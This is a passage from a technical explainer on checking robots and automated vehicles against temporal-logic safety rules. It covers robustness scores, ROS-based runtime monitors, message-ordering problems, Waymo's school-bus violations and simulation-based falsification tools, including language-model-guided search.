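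A cumulative score adds up the shortfalls over time, so it grows with both the depth and the length of a breach but doesn't separate the two. Carrying the scissors 40 cm too close for 0.1 s gives the same total as carrying them 4 cm too close for a full second, though the first is surely worse for the person. For rule C, it seems better to report the lowest margin and the time in breach separately.

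Rule B has a different problem, because its margin does not show how soon the arm stopped. Suppose "stopped" means a speed of at most 0.01 m/s. An arm that stands still then has a margin of 0.01 m/s, and "eventually" takes the highest margin in the window, so the arm scores 0.01 whether it stopped after 0.1 s or after 0.49 s. Time robustness measures how much of the half second was left, which is what an engineer wants to know. An arm that stops 0.4 s after a person comes near has 0.1 s to spare. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes time robustness as robustness against delays and advancements, and *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) defines one version for each direction. However, time robustness uses only the truth values of the predicates, so two breaches of rule C that last equally long would score the same even if one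 was 1 cm deep and the other 40 cm.

### Metres, newtons and hidden terms

Suppose an engineer adds to rule C that the gripper must not squeeze the scissors with more than 20 N. At some moment the distance margin is 0.05 m and the force margin is 3 N. The score is the lower number, 0.05, so the distance determines it. If the engineer had written distances in millimetres, the margins would be 50 and 3, and the force would determine the score. The verdict is the same either way, but the size of the score and the predicate that determines it depend on an arbitrary choice of units.

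Rule B mixes units even without the gripper. If a person stays 0.9 m away and the arm keeps moving at 0.3 m/s, "not near" scores −0.1 (metres) and "stopped" scores −0.29 (metres per second). The arrow's score is the higher of the two, −0.1. The reported size of the violation therefore reflects only how far inside the 1 m limit the person stood, and a faster arm would have received the same score.

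Fainekos and Pappas's theory avoids the conflict by assuming a single measure of distance for all the readings together, so the user must decide how many newtons are equivalent to a metre. Users usually do this by dividing each margin by a reference value. Dividing the two margins by their limits gives 0.05/0.5 = 0.10 and 3/20 = 0.15, whatever the units. The guarantee still holds in scaled form, so a score of 0.10 means that no disturbance below 5 cm in distance and 2 N in force can change the verdict, even if both occur at once. But the score is no longer in metres, and different reference values would give a different ranking.

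Some margins have no physical unit, such as centimetres, although the arithmetic is the same as for rule C. Kapoor and colleagues, whose predicates compare camera images with reference images, subtract the measured dissimilarity from a threshold of 0.409. In one example, four images have margins of 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.019, so "always" scores −0.019, the lowest of the four.

A minimum also hides every term except the worst. If one person is 0.46 m from the scissors, rule C scores −0.04 m whether a second person is 3 m or 0.47 m away. The simplest remedy is to also record the scores of the parts, which the monitor already has to compute. Other remedies change the formula. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) cites weighted versions, in which the user states which parts matter more, and versions based on generalised means, in which every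 part has some influence. It also cites smooth versions, which replace the minimum with an approximation that changes gradually. Smoothness helps an optimiser search for violations in simulation, but near zero the approximation can have the wrong sign.

### Scoring a run that has not finished

While the arm is still working, the monitor has no future readings, so it can only compute the range of scores that remain possible. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015) compute this range in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* by giving every future reading the interval of values it could take and applying the usual minima and maxima to the lower and upper ends of these intervals.

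For rule C, distance can't be below 0, so no future margin can be below −0.5 m. After the third sample, the score of the full run must therefore be between −0.5 m and 0.05 m. After the fourth, it must be between −0.5 m and −0.04 m. The verdict is now "violated" because the upper end of the range is negative. It would be "satisfied" if the lower end were positive, and it is "undecided" while zero lies between the two ends.

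Stopping a simulation as soon as the verdict is certain also saves computing time. Deshmukh and colleagues tested this on large models from the car industry and on an automatic grading system for an online course. In most experiments, stopping early cut simulation time by 10–20%, and the monitoring added less than 1%.

Past-time rules need no such range. *SPECOLA* (2026), a tool that scores robots in simulators, uses only past-time formulas. *RTAMT* (2020), a tool that generates online monitors, also accepts formulas about the future if their time windows are bounded. For rule B, a monitor can wait half a second and then compute the exact score.

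Windows require some care with computing time. To find the lowest margin of the last 1,000 readings, a simple program would compare 1,000 numbers every time a reading arrives. Deshmukh and colleagues use a faster method by Daniel Lemire, which keeps a short queue of candidates:

1. When a new margin arrives, delete from the back of the queue every margin that is at least as high. The new one is as low or lower and will stay in the window longer, so the deleted ones can never be the minimum again.
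2. Add the new margin at the back.
3. Remove the margin at the front if it has left the window.
4. The margin now at the front is the minimum.

With the five margins of rule C and a window of three samples, 0.22 replaces 0.40 in the queue, 0.05 replaces 0.22, and −0.04 replaces 0.05. The last margin, 0.08, joins the queue behind −0.04 and becomes the minimum two samples later if nothing lower has arrived by then. Each reading enters the queue once and leaves at most once, so the average work per reading does not grow with the window length.

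How much a monitor must store depends on the formula. Rule C requires one number, the lowest margin so far. Rule B without its deadline also requires only one. At each reading, the monitor takes the lower of the stored number and the score of "not near", then stores the higher of that result and the score of "stopped". With the deadline, the monitor must store the last half second of readings, about five at ten readings a second. Deshmukh and colleagues proved that memory is similarly bounded for several common patterns of formula, if there is a known minimum time between readings.

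A monitor needs no memory to score G F home, the rule that the arm keeps returning home, because on a finite recording the rule's score equals the score of "home" at the last reading.

### Violations after the first

The range of possible scores can only shrink as readings arrive, so a past violation hides whatever follows. In the table for rule C, the person moves away again at 0.4 s, but the upper end stays at −0.04 m and would remain there even if the person later came back to 0.47 m. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a vehicle whose speed must stay below 10. The speed passes the limit at time 20, exceeds it by 5 at time 30, and is back below it at time 35. A second violation lasts from 40 to 45. From time 30 on, the upper end stays at −5, so it shows neither the recovery nor the second violation.

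Earlier work restarted the monitor after each violation, which reveals the second violation but not that the first is easing. Zhang and colleagues instead compute how far the current reading is from contributing to a violation. For rule C, this is the current margin, −0.04 m at 0.3 s and 0.08 m at 0.4 s. For rules with deadlines, the calculation must also include whether the deadline has passed. The lowest of these numbers so far equals the upper end of the usual range, so no information is lost. In their experiments, the monitoring took little extra time. Unlike that upper end, the new number can become positive again after a violation, so an operator who sees only its current value could miss that the arm has already broken the rule.

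## Running monitors on real robots

The examples so far assumed that every reading reaches the monitor in the right order and with the correct timestamp. On a real robot, the readings come from programs that run at different speeds, often on different computers, and the monitor has to collect them without interfering with the robot's operation.

### Attaching a monitor

Many research and industrial robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), whose current version is ROS 2. Their software consists of separate programs, called nodes, which exchange messages in three ways. A topic carries a stream of messages, such as the distance to the nearest person. A service answers a single request. An action handles a task that takes time, such as moving the arm to the box. One node sends a goal, and another accepts or rejects it, reports progress and returns a result.

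A monitor can run as an extra node that only observes, subscribing to the topics its formula needs. If it crashes, the robot keeps working unchecked. A monitor can also be placed between two nodes to intercept commands. For example, it can receive the planner's command to open the gripper and block it if it would break a rule. This prevents the violation, but every command has to wait for the monitor to check it, and if the monitor crashes, no command gets through.

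ROSMonitoring, a tool for ROS, supports both arrangements. The user lists the channels to intercept in a configuration file, and a generator writes the nodes that intercept them. A separate program, the oracle, evaluates the formula and sends back verdicts, so an engineer can change the logic without editing the robot's code.

ROSMonitoring originally handled topics and later services. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026) added actions in *ROSMonitoring in Action*. Actions are harder to block because ROS 2 builds each one from two topics and three services. If the monitor silently dropped a forbidden goal, the sender would keep waiting for an answer, so the monitor has to send back a rejection. Once the receiving node has accepted a goal, the monitor has to send it a cancel request. Blocking only the progress messages would hide the movement from the planner without stopping the arm.

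One experiment tested a monitor on a simulated wheeled robot with an arm. The robot's navigation software does not track what the arm is doing, and its arm planner does not track whether the robot is driving. The monitor tracked both and enforced three LTL rules, one of which forbids any new request to open the gripper while the robot drives. In one test, the robot had to carry a box for 5 m and received a request to open the gripper after 2 m. It dropped the box without the monitor, but with the monitor the gripper stayed closed and the robot reached its destination. The experimenters had planted the conflicting requests, so the test shows that the monitor can block them, but not that it would find a fault nobody knew about.

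### Messages that arrive late, out of order or not at all

Suppose the arm reaches the box and then opens its gripper, but the monitor for rule A receives the gripper message before the position message. It reports "violated", and that verdict is final, so the position message cannot correct it.

Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *ROSMonitoring 2.0*, ran into this problem with software for a firefighting drone, in which one node publishes the battery level, a second reports the battery's status and a third sets warning lights. Messages on a single topic generally arrive in order, but messages on different topics often arrived out of order, and every run produced frequent false alarms. To fix this, they gave each topic a buffer. Once every buffer holds at least one message, the monitor passes on the message with the earliest time stamp, and repeats this until a buffer is empty.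 They proved that this restores the order of publication as long as each topic delivers its own messages in order. With the buffers, all verdicts in their experiments were correct.

However, one empty buffer holds up all the others. The drone's lights need a new setting only when the battery crosses a threshold, so after the first request, messages piled up until the 60th battery reading. At 25 readings a second, that takes about two seconds, too slow for an arm that must stop within half a second. The buffers can also cause a deadlock, in which a node waits for a message that the monitor holds until that node sends one of its own. If a sensor fails completely, its buffer stays empty and the monitor stops giving any verdicts. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues planned to add time limits, but a message that arrives after its limit would again be out of order. In 2024, the reordering worked only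 in the first version of ROS.

A lost message leaves a gap in the trace. In the sampling example for rule C, one missing reading doubles the change in distance that the monitor could overlook, from 0.2 m to 0.4 m. If the lost message is the one showing the arm over the box, the monitor for rule A will raise a false alarm at the next release. ROS 2 can resend lost messages, but then they arrive late.

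Time stamps help only if the clocks agree. If the clock of the camera that detects people is 0.1 s behind the arm's clock, a stop after 0.45 s looks like a stop after 0.55 s, and the monitor reports a false violation of rule B. If the camera's clock is 0.1 s ahead, a stop after 0.55 s looks like a stop after 0.45 s, and the monitor misses a real violation.

A monitor that runs on the robot's own computer uses the same clock as the robot, so the two don't need to be synchronised (Schirmer, 2025, *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*). It also gets its data faster and can read internal values such as processor load. A monitor on a separate computer has access to less data and takes more effort to synchronise, but a crash on one computer does not bring down the other. Ideally, the signals already travel over a shared data line that the monitor can read passively.

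### The cost of checking

Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured how much their monitor slows down a robot's software. Their benchmark used tasks that finish within milliseconds and an oracle that always returned "no violation", so the results exclude the time needed to evaluate a formula. They tested 7,600 settings five times each, and the median slowdown was 6.5-fold. In the largest setting, 400 tasks took 8.8 s with the monitor, compared with 0.9 s without it.

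The added time per task is more useful for predicting the effect on a real robot. It was about 5–8 ms when one node repeatedly sent tasks to another, and it rose with the number and size of the messages. An extra 8 ms hardly matters for an arm that takes 5 s to carry an object to the box, but it matters a great deal when messages are frequent, because the monitor checks them one at a time. If a distance sensor sends 200 readings a second and each check takes 6 ms, ten seconds of readings take 12 s to check. The last verdict then comes 2 s late, and the delay keeps growing. The benchmark also ran only one task at a time. Messages from several simultaneous tasks would queue for the same connection to the oracle.

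On the drone, monitoring the light service without reordering added negligible delay. An engineer can therefore reduce delay most by monitoring only the messages the formula needs and reordering only those whose order matters.

### Which tool to use

| Tool | Rules written in | Output | Runs on |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTAMT | STL | robustness score | ordinary computer |
| ROSMonitoring | any language with an oracle, including past-time LTL, MTL and STL | verdict; can also block messages | ordinary computer, as a ROS node |
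| RTLola | equations over streams of data | computed values and alarms | ordinary computer or programmable chip |
| R2U2 | LTL with a time window on each operator | verdict for each moment | embedded processor or programmable chip |
| FRET, Ogma and Copilot | structured English | alarm | embedded processor, as C code |

RTAMT is suited to measuring how close the arm came to a person, and ROSMonitoring to stopping a command. RTLola, R2U2 and Copilot are used mainly in aerospace, where a monitor must not run out of memory in flight. For most specifications in these languages, an engineer can calculate the monitor's memory use before take-off. A monitor on a programmable chip also takes no computing time from the flight software. ROSMonitoring, whose nodes are Python programs that exchange text with the oracle, offers no comparable limit on its response time.

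The last row of the table lists a chain of three NASA tools. In FRET, an engineer would write rule B roughly as "when person_near the arm shall within 0.5 seconds satisfy stopped", and FRET turns it into a temporal formula. Ogma translates the formula for Copilot, which generates the monitor's C code. Ogma can also wrap that code as a ROS 2 node. The engineer never edits a formula by hand but still has to connect names such as "person_near" to sensor data.

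Monitoring tools differ in how well they support ROS. In 2024, according to Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues, RTAMT's link to ROS could read topics only, and the monitors from NASA's chain could report violations but not block them. A newer adapter connects RTLola to topics and services. Paltrinieri and Ferrando know of no other ROS tool that follows an action from goal to result. An engineer would need this tracking for a rule such as "no gripper command while the robot is driving".

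### Uncrewed aircraft

Schirmer, who worked on uncrewed aircraft at the German Aerospace Center, used aviation regulations and standards to identify rules that a monitor could check. These range from the health of a single sensor to the behaviour of the whole aircraft. They include rules about timing, statistics (such as a sensor's average error) and space (such as staying inside a permitted zone).

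Rules about a whole mission quickly become unreadable when written as a single formula. Many robots already use behaviour trees, which break a task into steps and specify their order and which are fallbacks. Schirmer's temporal behaviour trees keep that structure and attach temporal formulas to the steps. For the arm, the tree could be a sequence of grasping, carrying and releasing, with the formula for rule C attached to carrying. Engineers who already have a behaviour tree for their robot can reuse its structure for the monitor.

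The tree also helps after a violation. One algorithm splits a recording into segments and assigns each to a part of the tree, so the engineer can see which step went wrong. Another finds the smallest change to the recording that would make it satisfy the specification. For a late stop under rule B, the repaired recording might show the arm braking 0.1 s earlier. Schirmer tried both algorithms on an autonomous landing on a ship's deck.

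In flight tests, Schirmer used monitors to check whether an aircraft stayed inside its permitted zone (geofencing) and on its planned path, and to cross-check a machine-learning component. According to Schirmer, the results confirm that the monitors protect both the learned component and the flight. Geofencing is relatively easy to monitor, though, because a satellite receiver supplies the aircraft's position directly, so the monitor doesn't need to interpret camera images.

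### Robot-assisted surgery

Surgeons control the arms of a surgical robot remotely, usually without feeling any resistance. In *Run-time Monitoring for Robot-Assisted Surgery*, Gogoladze, Alechina and colleagues propose a monitor that would warn the surgeon about risky movements during the removal of part of the oesophagus, a procedure that takes more than 100 training cases to master. They worked with medical experts to collect rules, for example that the tools must stay a safe distance from the aorta, must not touch each other and must stay in the camera's view.

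The distance to the aorta can only come from the video, and the team had no reliable way to identify anatomy in real time. Their preliminary work therefore uses only the movement of the robot's arms, recorded on a research robot during two stitches. They wrote finite-trace LTL formulas for the direction of stitching, for pauses and for tools that leave the view. They don't report how often the monitor was right, so the work shows only that such rules can be written formally.

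The example formula for a hesitant movement requires the tool's speed to be above a threshold in one sample, below it in the next and above it again in the third, so it detects only dips that last exactly one sample. At 100 samples a second, it would miss a surgeon's half-second hesitation.

Warning thresholds are also hard to set. A warning when the distance to the aorta reaches zero is correct but too late, while a warning at 1 cm would go off during work that has to be done that close. Gogoladze and colleagues suggest that the threshold should depend on the phase of the operation and on the tool's speed and direction. The threshold for hesitant or aggressive movements may also depend on the surgeon, so they plan to learn each surgeon's normal pattern from recordings.

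### What happens after an alarm

Engineers have to decide what an alarm triggers. Logging the violation is enough when the aim is to improve the next software version. A warning is useful if somebody can act on it in time, as a surgeon can. For rule B, warning a human operator would be pointless, because half a second leaves hardly any time to react.

The robot can also refuse a single command and carry on with everything else, as the simulated robot did when it kept driving with its gripper closed. This works only if a command would start the violation. A person can break Rule C, for example, by walking up to an arm that has received no new command.

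A more ambitious response is to hand control to a simpler controller that engineers have proved safe or tested thoroughly. SOTER, a system that Paltrinieri and Ferrando cite, does this on top of ROS. The monitor has to switch while the simpler controller can still prevent the violation. Suppose the monitor receives a distance reading every 0.1 s, switching takes another 0.1 s, and the person and the scissors approach each other at 2 m/s. The distance can then shrink by 0.4 m before the simpler controller takes over. To keep the scissors 0.5 m away, the monitor must switch at 0.9 m, or earlier if the arm needs time to retreat. This margin also causes more interruptions when nothing would have gone wrong.

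Stopping is often not the safest response. A drone that stops its motors falls. In the surgical proposal, a pause of more than a few seconds is a reason for a warning, because it may mean that something is going wrong. The robot arm obeyed rule B by standing still while holding the scissors, and the person then walked to within 0.4 m of the scissors. Retreating would have served rule C better. A self-driving car that stops can block an ambulance. A feature meant to avoid such blocking led to the best-documented recent case of a robot breaking a safety rule on public roads.

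### Self-driving cars and stopped school buses

In Texas, as elsewhere in the US, drivers must stop for a school bus when it is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, repeatedly failed to stay stopped for such buses. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The software was designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. After an update changed how it predicted the behaviour of other road users, the software sometimes classified the car as being in the way and drove on while the bus's signals were still active.

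Waymo found what it later identified as the first such event through its field monitoring. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. In October, the company's engineers traced the cause while analysing a rise in the rate of such events. The filing doesn't explain how the field monitoring recognises an event, but checking recorded drives in this way is close to offline monitoring. The last car was corrected eight weeks after the first known event.

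Also on 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus and passed close to children who were getting off. The regulator learned of the problem from the media: NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the record that opened the federal investigation on 17 October, lists one media report and none from the manufacturer. Investigators thought earlier incidents were highly likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. The recall filing gives no location for Waymo's 22 September event, so it may be the Atlanta incident.

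Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded Waymo cars passing them illegally. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, an assistant chief of the school district's police said that no bus driver had reported the cars and that the district discovered the violations when it reviewed its footage after the Atlanta incident. The same officer explained how violations are detected in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Software flags a possible violation and sends the video to a contractor, whose staff filter out clips that do not look like offences. The district's police then make the final decision.

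In a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD's lawyers counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. Waymo finished installing the fix only on 17 November, so some of the cars involved in those five may still have had the old software. Waymo's filing mentions 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. The district's count goes back to August, before most cars had received the faulty update, so the two numbers probably do not cover the same behaviour.

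#### What an onboard monitor would have needed

The rule can be written as a short formula, *always (bus signals active → not passing the bus)*. A rule that applied only once the car had stopped would have missed the event of 22 September, in which the car slowed down but did not stop. The monitor would also need an exact definition of "active". NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a list of questions to Waymo, covers passing a bus while the arm is just beginning to extend and while loading is coming to an end. A monitor that waited for a fully extended arm would miss some of these cases.

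In the autumn fault, the cars had probably recognised the school bus, since Waymo says they were yielding to it before they moved on. A monitor that read the car's perception output, without access to the planner's reasoning, could have raised an alarm as soon as the car pulled away. If the monitor could also block the planner's commands before they reached the wheels, it could have held the car in place. Waymo's fix had a similar effect, since the new software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus.

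The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to reconstruct an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms, and asked a remote human assistant whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. A monitor that accepted the assistant's answer would have reported no violation. To catch the violation, it would have needed its own classification of the signals from the camera images, and a rule to keep the car stopped when that classification conflicted with the assistant's answer.

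#### Violations without a witness

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This shows that the violations continued, but not that they became more frequent. The period after the fix was much longer than the period before it, and by then the school district, two federal agencies and the press were looking for violations.

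Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Schools are closed for much of the summer, and a citation requires a camera on the bus, software that flags the clip and people who agree with the software. A district without cameras could therefore have had as many violations as Austin and recorded none.

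To calculate a violation rate, investigators need to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus, including the times they behaved correctly. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for that number and for how the company had first learned of each incident. If Waymo counts encounters from what its cars recognised, it will miss any case where a car drove past a bus without recognising it, and the car would not have recorded a violation either.

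## Searching for violations in simulation

On the road, nobody can arrange for a car to meet a thousand stopped school buses in a day. In a simulator, engineers can, and they can change the details of each encounter until the car breaks the rule. They call an automated search for such a run falsification. It repeats five steps:

1. Choose a scenario, such as a person walking up to the arm at a certain speed.
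2. Simulate the robot in this scenario and record the trace.
3. Compute the trace's robustness score for the rule.
4. If the score is negative, stop, because the trace violates the rule.
5. Otherwise, choose a new scenario that seems likely to score lower, and go back to step 2.

A successful search ends with a counterexample, a scenario that engineers can replay until they understand what went wrong.

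### Three simulations of rule B

Suppose the simulated arm starts braking when a person is 1.5 m away and takes 0.8 s to stop. The search varies only the person's walking speed, and the score is how much of rule B's half second is left when the arm stops.

At 1 m/s, the person takes 0.5 s to get from 1.5 m to 1 m. The arm then needs another 0.3 s, so it stops with 0.2 s to spare. The search next tries a person who walks 0.5 m/s faster. The score falls, so it takes another step in the same direction:

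| Simulation | Walking speed | Arm stops after the person comes within 1 m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 m/s | 0.30 s | 0.20 s |
| 2 | 1.5 m/s | 0.47 s | 0.03 s |
| 3 | 2.0 m/s | 0.55 s | −0.05 s |

The third simulation violates rule B, and the search stops.

### Choosing the next scenario

An engineer could try every speed if speed were the only variable, but most scenarios have more. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses ten numbers to describe how a driver operates the throttle and brake of a simulated car for 50 s. Trying just ten values of each number would require ten billion simulations.

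Simulated annealing makes small random changes to the current scenario. It keeps every change that lowers the score and occasionally one that raises it, which helps it escape local minima. As the search goes on, it accepts fewer changes that raise the score.

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scenarios simulated so far. The model gives an expected score and an uncertainty for any untried scenario, and the search next simulates one whose score could plausibly be low. This takes extra computation, which is worthwhile when each simulation is slow.

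An evolutionary search works on a population of scenarios. It favours those with the lowest scores, combines parts of them (for example, the traffic from one with the weather from another) and changes some values at random.

Other tools learn from earlier simulations. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes several that took part in this year's falsification competition. ARIsTEO learns a fast substitute for the simulator, searches it for violations, and checks any it finds in the real simulator. If a violation does not occur there, ARIsTEO uses the result to improve the substitute. CRLFal trains a neural network by trial and error to choose the inputs while the simulation is running. The network's reward at each step depends on how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation.

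### Flat and misleading scores

These methods all depend on differences in score between runs, but the ordinary STL score for rule B is the same for every run in which the arm stops in time. A search based on that score would be no better than guessing walking speeds at random.

*PGFUZZ* (Kim, Ozmen and colleagues, 2021) deals with the same problem in testing control software for drones. One of its rules allows a drone to release its parachute only if its motors are armed, it is not in an acrobatic mode, it is not climbing and it is above a minimum altitude. Nothing can break the rule until the parachute opens, so the score stays at 1. The tool therefore also scores each condition separately. In the paper's example, more throttle made the drone climb, which brought one condition closer to failing, so the tool stored that input for reuse. The score for the whole rule was still 1 after five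 steps, but it dropped to −0.02 at the sixth, when the parachute opened at 106 m while the drone was climbing.

A score can also lead the search in the wrong direction. Under one rule in the competition, if a car's engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 s, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 s. To break this rule, the car has to go fast while its engine turns slowly. But if the engine reaches 3,500, the score is 500 whatever the car's speed, because the score for an "if, then" rule is the higher of two margins and the speed margin can't exceed 35. The search can then lower the score only by slowing the engine, most easily by using less throttle, which also slows the car. ForeSee, another competitor, avoids such comparisons by computing numerical scores for selected parts of the formula and treating the rest as true or false.

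Some tools combine the score with other measures. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), FalsifyAI, which tests neural-network controllers, also measures how much of the network's behaviour the tests have covered. It uses this coverage to find new kinds of scenario, then searches around the promising ones for lower scores.

A search that stops at the first violation may also find only the easiest way to break a rule. For example, a car can violate China's yellow-light rule by hesitating after it has reached the stop line or by rushing through when it had room to stop. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) splits each formula into the different ways of violating it. *Always ((a or b) → c)* gives two targets, a moment when a holds without c and a moment when b holds without c. Its evolutionary search removes each target after hitting it and continues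 with the others.

### Faults in drone and driving software

Kim and colleagues used PGFuzz to test three widely used drone control programs, ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi, against 56 rules written in metric temporal logic. In 48 hours, PGFuzz found 156 previously unknown faults, and the developers acknowledged 106 of them. Random search over the same inputs found 63, all arithmetic errors that crash the software.

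Most of the faults that PGFuzz itself found, 90 of 156, were also software crashes. All 90 broke the same simple rule, that the drone must keep sending signals to its ground station. Detecting a crash hardly requires temporal logic, but the formulas were more useful for the 31 faults in the programs' logic. For example, when a user released the parachute manually, ArduPilot checked only the altitude, not the other three conditions.

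Sun and colleagues could write 57 of 60 Chinese traffic rules as formulas but could test only 24, often because the simulator's maps lacked features such as railway tracks. Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, violated 14 of the 24, and 173 of the generated tests ended in an accident.

Developers can also use the violations as training data. Zhong's *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* reports finding 10–39% more distinct violations than the best competing method. Retraining the driving controller on these violations reduced their number in the new version.

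### Language models as search tools

A language model can use the names of inputs such as throttle and brake, which an ordinary optimiser treats only as columns of numbers. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave a language model the formula, the names, the results of recent simulations and the moment that determined each score. In one task, the simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 s. Full throttle throughout the simulation breaks the rule with a peak of 120.2 in that period, while full throttle followed by none produces a peak of 119.6. The language model found a violation with its first simulation in all ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations each.

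The language model matched or beat the best results from the 2025 competition on 14 of 21 benchmark rules. It found no violations of four rules, but it had only 100 simulations per run, while the other tools had 1,500.

The 2026 competition included a different tool of this kind, GLLMPro, which uses GPT-5. The table gives the average number of simulations before the first violation, for four rules about the same simulated car:

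| Rule | Random search | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 s | none found | 31 | 1 |
| Speed stays below 35 for 4 s if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm | 157 | 34 | 31 |
| After a shift into first gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 s | 21 | 41 | 36 |
| After a shift into fourth gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 s | 48 | 23 | 161 |

GLLMPro did best where common knowledge suggests how to break the rule, such as using full throttle to make a car go fast. It needed more simulations than random search on the two gear rules, where a violation depends on timing. The car model has also been a public benchmark for about a decade, so GPT-5's training data may include solutions.

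The organisers named no winner among the eight tools. They rechecked the reported counterexamples and found that some were invalid. FalCAuN, for instance, checks the signal only at sampled moments, so the organisers found no violation in some of its counterexamples when they evaluated the full signal.

Language models can also write the scenarios. *Chat2Scenic* (2026) uses them to generate scenarios for automated driving, and *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) starts from STL formulas that a language model drafted. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues point out that most such generators for driving use a pass-or-fail result, which does not show when a run came close to a violation.

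### When the search finds nothing

Falsification is good at finding bugs, but Manganaris and colleagues stress that it gives no guarantee when it finds none. For example, one competition rule limits the pressure in a steam condenser. None of the tools that tried in 2026 found a violation, and neither did random search in ten runs of 1,500 simulations. But in 2025 a tool called FReaK, which did not take part in 2026, found one in all ten runs, after 45 simulations on average.

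Random sampling can put an upper limit on the rate of violations. If 1,500 independent random simulations contain no violation, an engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.2% of scenarios drawn in the same way would contain one. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of simulations. At a rate of 0.2%, an arm that meets 1,000 people a day would still commit about two violations a day. The calculation does not apply to a guided search, because each scenario depends on the earlier ones.

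Part-X, a guided method in the competition, estimates 95% limits on the share of violating scenarios. Some of these limits are clearly wrong. For the rule that the car must stay in second gear for 2.5 s, the upper limit was zero, although Part-X itself found violations in all ten runs and random search needed only about 74 simulations to find one. The upper limit was also zero for a rule about the distance between cars in a line, although CRLFal found violations of it in eight of ten runs.

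A clean result also covers only the kinds of input that the search could produce. Random search found a violation of the first-gear rule in 1 of 10 runs in the part of the competition where teams choose the form of the input signals, and in all 10 runs in the part where throttle and brake jump between constant values.

### Checking every case within limits

The simplified arm's violations can be calculated without a search. At walking speed v, the person takes 0.5/v seconds to get from 1.5 m to 1 m, and the arm stops in time if this is at least 0.3 s. It therefore keeps rule B at every speed up to 1.67 m/s and breaks it at every higher speed, which no number of simulations could establish.

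For larger models, engineers can use an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Ain, Kole and colleagues use one to check single-drone missions. Their model tracks the drone's position, battery and mission stage in discrete steps. It treats obstacles, no-fly zones and altitude limits as unknowns that can take any value within set bounds.

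The solver looks for a combination of surroundings and flight path that violates the mission's requirements, and returns it as a counterexample if one exists. If none exists, the mission is correct in every environment that the model allows, whereas a search would have tried only a sample of them.

The proof does not extend beyond the bounds, so one more obstacle than the model allows could still cause a failure. It also covers only the model, not the drone's software. ArduPilot's documentation lists four conditions for releasing the parachute, so a model built from it would have checked them all, and the solver would have proved the rule correct. PGFuzz found the fault because it ran the actual program.

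### Simulated violations and real ones

A simulator can be wrong too. Suppose the simulated arm stops in 0.8 s but the real arm takes 0.9 s. The real arm then breaks rule B whenever someone walks faster than 1.25 m/s, an ordinary pace, while a search in the simulator at speeds up to 1.6 m/s would find no violations. Engineers can guard against this by having the search also vary the braking time within the range they have measured on real arms.

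Researchers can also repeat the violations on a physical robot. Kim and colleagues report that they could reproduce on a real drone all the violations they found in simulation. This is encouraging, but many of these faults were programming errors, which depend little on how accurately the simulator models flight. Reproducing known violations also cannot reveal those that did not occur in simulation. In Sun and colleagues' tests, Apollo received the true positions of all surrounding objects because its perception software was still under development. The tests therefore could not find violations caused by Apollo failing to detect a pedestrian.

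Conversely, a search can find violations that would never happen outside the simulator. Sun and colleagues' search can put obstacles anywhere, even "a meteorite on the crosswalk". Without a limit on the person's speed, the search for violations of rule B could return a person running faster than any sprinter. Engineers can restrict the inputs, as Kim and colleagues did when they excluded commands that switch off a drone's engines. But children do run up to the table, and limiting people to 1.6 m/s in the arm's simulation would exclude those cases too.

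Engineers may also disagree about what is realistic. ArduPilot's developers acknowledged 71 crashes caused by unsafe parameter values but did not plan to fix them. They argued that users are responsible for the values they enter, and that checking every parameter would take up scarce memory on the drone. Kim and colleagues also consider attackers, who could enter such values on purpose. Changing only the drone's configuration parameters was enough to trigger 120 of the 156 faults.

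## Predicting violations before they happen

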